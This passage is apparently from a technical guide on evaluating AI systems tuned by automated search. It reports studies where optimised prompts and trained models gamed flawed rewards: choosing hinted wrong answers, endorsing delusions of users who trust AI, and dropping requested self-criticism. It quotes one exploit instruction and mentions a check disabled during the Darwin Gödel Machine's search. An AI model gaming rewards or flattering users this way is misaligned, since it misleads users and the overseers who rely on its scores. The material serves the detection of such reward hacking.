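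Checking the result with a second evaluator misses any error that both evaluators share, and these errors matter more after a search. Suppose classifier A guided the search and classifier B did not, each misses 10% of harmful replies, and B misses half of the harmful replies that A misses. Once the search has removed everything A flags, the only harmful replies left are those A misses, so B catches 50% of them instead of its usual 90%. A team can estimate this figure before the search by collecting harmful replies that A scores as safe and counting how many B flags. If B flags few of them, it adds little as a check.

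### Human ratings

People can catch errors that both classifiers make. They should rate replies from the two systems in mixed order, without knowing which system wrote each one. A random sample gives the overall rate of harm, and extra replies on which the classifiers disagree show where the automatic scores are wrong. The sample must also include replies that both classifiers scored as safe, because checking only flagged replies cannot reveal harm that both missed.

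The same procedure can test a language model used as a judge. Biddulph and Carroll gave two annotators their judges' instructions and 120 of the items the judges had labelled, without the judges' answers. The judges agreed with the annotators on 88% of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 93%. Good overall agreement can still hide a consistent error in one category. In one, the judge marked 8 of 15 prompts as describing an exploit, while both annotators marked 11.

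Human ratings miss rare harms because few teams can pay people to read thousands of replies. Raters without medical training may also accept a confident answer with the wrong drug dose. Raters often disagree on milder harms, as Vidgen and colleagues' annotators did.

### Needless refusals and lost skills

The test should also give both systems harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, along with ordinary tasks that the fitness function did not measure. This reveals blanket refusal and the kind of forgetting that Abdi and colleagues saw after training on Countdown. Scoring should count useful answers instead of looking for refusal phrases.

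These tests cover only the skills that someone included. A stable average can also hide a change. If a system answers 80% of questions correctly before and after the search, it may have gone from right to wrong on a tenth of the questions and from wrong to right on a different tenth. Comparing its answers before and after, question by question, would show this.

### Results by group and topic

Harm can be concentrated in a group that makes up little or none of the test set. In one of Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, a flawed reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI and correcting those of sceptical users. The highest-scoring prompt made the model agree with 92% of the trusting users. Testing only sceptical users would have missed the problem, and averaging over both groups would have greatly understated it.

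A breakdown by age or occupation would probably have shown nothing, because the researchers assigned trust independently of both. This step reveals only harm that differs between the groups someone chose to compare.

### What the search changed

Reading the change can reveal a strategy that no test case triggered. A reviewer can compare the old and new versions of code or a prompt line by line. The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers traced a disabled check by reading through the archive of code changes. For tuned weights, the nearest substitute is to measure KL divergence on many kinds of prompt and read the replies that changed most.

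Researchers have measured how much a prompt reveals to its reader. In a November 2026 study, Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA three deliberately flawed rewards.

| Environment | Task | What the flawed reward favours | What the true reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint at a wrong answer | The hinted answer if there is one, otherwise the correct answer | The correct answer |
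| Targeted Sycophancy | Replies to users with delusional beliefs | Agreement if the user trusts AI, otherwise a sensible correction | A sensible correction for everyone |
| Word Chain | Linking two words through common phrases, then criticising the result | Short chains that convince a grader who also reads the self-criticism | Valid chains and honest self-criticism |

The hints in the first environment take six forms, such as a claim by the user or a piece of grading code. In the third environment, the user asks for as many objections to the chain as possible, but any objection may lead the grader to reject it. The model therefore gets a higher reward by ignoring the request.

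The searches found these flaws. The table shows the highest-scoring prompt in each environment. For Hinted MMLU, it uses the version that leaks answers in the question's metadata. The last column counts only cases where the exploit was possible.

| Environment | Measured reward | True reward | Cases in which the model used the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 0.89 | 0.39 | 98% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
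| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

Biddulph and Carroll also used reinforcement learning to train the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the flawed rewards. For every test case in which a model used the exploit, a judge model checked whether the exploit was stated in the GEPA prompt or in the trained model's reasoning before it answered.

The exploit was usually explicit in GEPA's prompts. One included the instruction 'STATE "Valid." CONFIDENTLY for each connection'. It was explicit less often in the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning, and the difference was greatest in Word Chain. Among systems that used the exploit there in more than 60% of cases, it was explicit 93% of the time in prompts from searches told to look for exploits, and 1% of the time in the trained models' reasoning. In Targeted Sycophancy, the trained models that most often exploited the reward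 mentioned the strategy in their reasoning 45% of the time, still well below the rate for GEPA's prompts. The gap was narrower in Hinted MMLU, because the Qwen model tended to mention the hint in its reasoning even before training.

Some of these figures depend on which model is the judge. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 5 changed the verdict for 4% of the prompts but 18% of the reasoning samples. The 45% would have risen to about 75%, still below the figure for the prompts.

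A more serious concern is that three of the four versions of GEPA gave the optimiser explicit instructions to look for exploits, along with assurances that the setting was simulated and that its findings would help fix the reward. It is therefore not surprising that the resulting prompts describe exploits. In Hinted MMLU, ordinary GEPA gave almost the same results without these instructions. In each of the other two environments, only one of nine ordinary runs produced prompts that used the exploit in more than 60% of cases. In Word Chain, that run's prompts stated the exploit 32% of the time, far less than 93% but more than 1%.

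The choice of exploits also favours prompts, because a model can carry out all three without reasoning about them. For complicated exploits, such as those in programming tasks, a trained model's reasoning often reveals the exploit too.

### Deleting the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll then asked another language model to delete the offending instructions and leave the rest, a step they call sanitisation. On average, the measured reward fell, the true reward rose and the model used the exploits less often. A team choosing between the two versions by measured reward would therefore have picked the worse one.

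The deletion works less well when the editor isn't told which exploit to look for. In Word Chain, the researchers compared an editor that received a description of the exploit with one that received only a general definition of gaming. The figures are averages over nine runs.

| Prompt | True reward | Cases in which the model used the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised by GEPA | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited with a description of the exploit | 0.49 | 25% |
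| Edited with a general definition | 0.41 | 43% |

The editor with the general definition did not remove instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look like ordinary formatting rules to anyone who has not seen the user's request. A human reviewer should therefore read an evolved prompt alongside some typical user messages. In the other two environments, both editors did about equally well.

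Deleting an instruction can also leave others in the prompt that sustain the behaviour. In one case, the instruction to endorse delusions was removed, but an instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" remained, and the model continued to validate delusions with pseudoscience. An edited prompt is a new candidate, so it needs to go through the whole test procedure again.

Reading an optimised prompt, however carefully, shows only what the search added. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticised its own work under any prompt, so the exploit did not need to appear in the prompt GEPA produced. A prompt can also look worse than the behaviour it produces. Of 56 Hinted MMLU prompts that seldom produced the exploit, the judge flagged 30, mostly because they contained an instruction to game the reward that the model did not reliably follow.

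### How repeated tests use up an evaluator

An evaluator stays held out only while its results don't influence the search. If a team sees a poor Detoxify score, adjusts the fitness function and runs the search again, it has begun to select for good Detoxify scores. If the evaluator wrongly passes 5% of unsafe candidates and its errors are independent, a team that keeps submitting new unsafe candidates has a 64% chance of getting one through within 20 attempts.

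Once a team has used an evaluator to choose between candidates, new test cases alone do not make its scores reliable again, because the team has fitted the candidates to the evaluator's mistakes as well as to the old cases. It therefore makes sense to keep one evaluator and one set of prompts for a single final test, and to use others for decisions along the way.

How quickly reused test cases become unreliable depends on how much each result influences later choices. Choosing the best of 1,024 candidates from a list written in advance has 1,024 possible outcomes. A search that makes only ten comparisons, with each result determining what it tries next, can also end at any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different candidates. By the standard bound, the two procedures carry the same risk of overfitting, although the first used a hundred times as many candidates.

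### BBoxER and the limit on information

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) builds a method called BBoxER on this observation. BBoxER proposes a change to a model, runs the changed model on the whole data set, and gives the search algorithm only the result of comparing it with earlier models, not the score or any individual answers. For a given random seed, the final model depends on the data only through these comparison results. If each comparison has two possible results, $b$ comparisons can produce at most $2^b$ final models.

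The rest is a counting argument. For one model chosen before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average score on $s$ independent cases, each scored from 0 to 1, differs from its true average by $\epsilon$ or more. That chance is at most $2e^{-2s\epsilon^2}$. Adding up the chances for every model that the search could have produced gives

$$P(\text{gap} \ge \epsilon) \le 2^b \cdot 2e^{-2s\epsilon^2}.$$

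With 2,000 test cases and a gap of five percentage points, the chance for a single model is about 0.009%, and each further comparison doubles it.

| Comparisons | Possible final models | Upper limit on the chance of a five-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9% |
| 14 | 16,384 | Over 100%, so no guarantee |

Labiad and colleagues calculate that 8,000 cases allow 34 comparisons if the team accepts a 50% risk of a four-point gap. By the same formula, reducing the risk to 5% still allows 31, but also halving the gap to two points allows only three. Giving the search more information also reduces the number of comparisons allowed. A violation count from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so in this calculation reporting one count is equivalent to making nearly seven comparisons.

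Splitting the search into independent runs allows more comparisons within the same budget, because the numbers of possible outcomes from each run are added instead of multiplied. With three runs, the total number of comparisons can almost triple.

In one set of experiments, BBoxER tuned the normalisation layers of small models on school mathematics, using 150 comparisons in each of five runs. On held-out problems, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 80.0% to 82.9%, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama chat model from 77.3% to 77.8%. On six other tests of mathematics, science and common sense, no average score fell by more than half a point. These tests are a good example of how to check for lost skills, but none of them measured safety.

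With 150 comparisons and about 7,500 training problems, the formula above rules out only gaps larger than about eight points. A sharper inequality gives tighter limits if scores vary little between cases, but a held-out test was still better evidence that gains of this size were real.

The bound limits the difference between the score on the test cases and the score on new cases. Both scores come from the same evaluator, so the bound doesn't show whether the fitness function measures the right thing. If a toxicity classifier rates polite instructions for making a poison as non-toxic, BBoxER can guarantee that it will do the same on new prompts. Limiting the information the search receives doesn't stop it from selecting bad candidates that score well either, because a single comparison is enough to choose a chatbot that refuses everything over an ordinary one.

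### Combining evaluators during the search

Several evaluators might catch what a single one misses. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, tried this in a search for programs that solve 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle. Language models wrote both the programs and the fitness functions used to rank them, and the search ended with 414 programs and 42 functions.

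Each function ranks all the programs. The method measures how well each pair of functions agrees using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A function's weight is its median agreement with the others, or zero if that median is negative. Older functions gradually lose weight. The consensus is the weighted average of the ranks.

Comparison with the consensus revealed at least one misleading score. A fitness function written by an expert predicted performance on large puzzles from results on small ones. It ranked one program second although nobody had tested that program on more than 320 variables, whereas the consensus ranked it 172nd.

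Its effect on the search was less clear. The researchers compared searches by the largest puzzle size at which the best program solved more than half of the test puzzles. Every search started from a program that reached 453 variables on this measure.

| Fitness function | Largest size solved |
|---|---|
| Consensus | 1,280 |
| Consensus, without a model that reviews the weights | 905 |
| Expert's function alone, first run | 2,560 |
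| Expert's function alone, second run | 640 |

The expert's function produced both the best and the worst results in this table, and one or two runs per method are too few to rank the methods reliably.

Agreement is also a poor guide when most evaluators share a mistake. In this study, a group of 23 similar functions held 74% of the total weight, and 90% after the reviewing model adjusted it. For a safety example, suppose three toxicity classifiers penalise the word "gay" and agree with one another at 0.8, while a fourth does not penalise it and agrees with each of them at −0.1. Weighting by agreement would give each of the three biased classifiers a third of the weight and the fourth none.

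It would be safer to require a candidate to pass every evaluator separately, or to have human raters review cases where the evaluators' scores disagree. An evaluator whose score counts towards the consensus is also part of the search, so it can no longer serve as a held-out check.

### Evaluators that change during the search

Another response to gaming is to replace the evaluator when a better one is available. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search that improves agents and their evaluators together. Changing the evaluator freely would make scores from different times incomparable, so the search keeps it fixed for a period. It then compares the evaluator with challengers on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels. A challenger takes over only if a cautious lower estimate of its accuracy on the anchor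 is higher than the current evaluator's. After a replacement, the search erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

Erasing the old scores mattered because, when the researchers kept them, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents. Rankings before and after a replacement correlated at 0.90 or more.

They compared the method with a similar search that kept its evaluators fixed.

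| Task | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks solved (DeepSWE) | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Written papers accepted by four model reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Average grade for mathematical proofs, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The programming result comes from objective tests, but the percentages are consistent with a test set of 112 tasks, in which case the difference is only eight tasks. In the other two rows, the search with changing evaluators also ran several times longer. With about the same budget, the proof grade was equal at 3.73 and the acceptance rate was 38.8%. Other language models judged the papers, and no human reviewed them. The method itself produced one of the four reviewers, but without that reviewer the result is still 44% against 26%. Without the method's own grader, its average proof grade falls to 4.03, just below the 4.08 of a hand-designed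 system.

The most relevant result for safety concerns the evaluators' bias towards AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted these papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues rewarded later reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, as well as for matching the human decisions on the anchor. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers and 29 to 31% of the AI-written ones. It was 80% accurate on human-written papers, somewhat less accurate than the lenient reviewer.

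A safety team could use the same idea to collect replies that got past an old classifier and train a new one to catch them, but people should label the replies first. The paper search treated every accepted AI-written paper as one to reject, whatever its quality. A toxicity classifier trained the same way would learn to flag harmless replies.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge on their project's website that the anchor limits the evaluation to what its labels can already measure. If the anchor contains rude replies but no polite, dangerous ones, a new classifier can win every comparison and still miss the dangerous ones. The search also uses the anchor repeatedly, so the final test needs labels from elsewhere. Iacob and colleagues kept separate test data and used them only after the search.

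### What to disclose

Anyone who publishes the result of a search for safer behaviour should disclose:

- the full fitness function, including weights, limits, prompts and the exact version of each classifier
- what the search could change, what feedback it received, and whether anyone asked it to look for exploits
- the number of runs and evaluations, including failed and excluded runs, and how the team chose the final candidate
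- every occasion on which someone looked at held-out results, and what changed afterwards
- violation counts and numbers of cases for the original and final systems, under each evaluator and for each group and topic
- how many replies people rated, how the team selected them, and how often the raters agreed
- changes in needless refusals and in skills that the fitness function did not measure
- the new prompt or code, or for tuned weights the KL divergence on varied prompts
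- any exploit that the team found, how it removed the exploit, and the results of testing again
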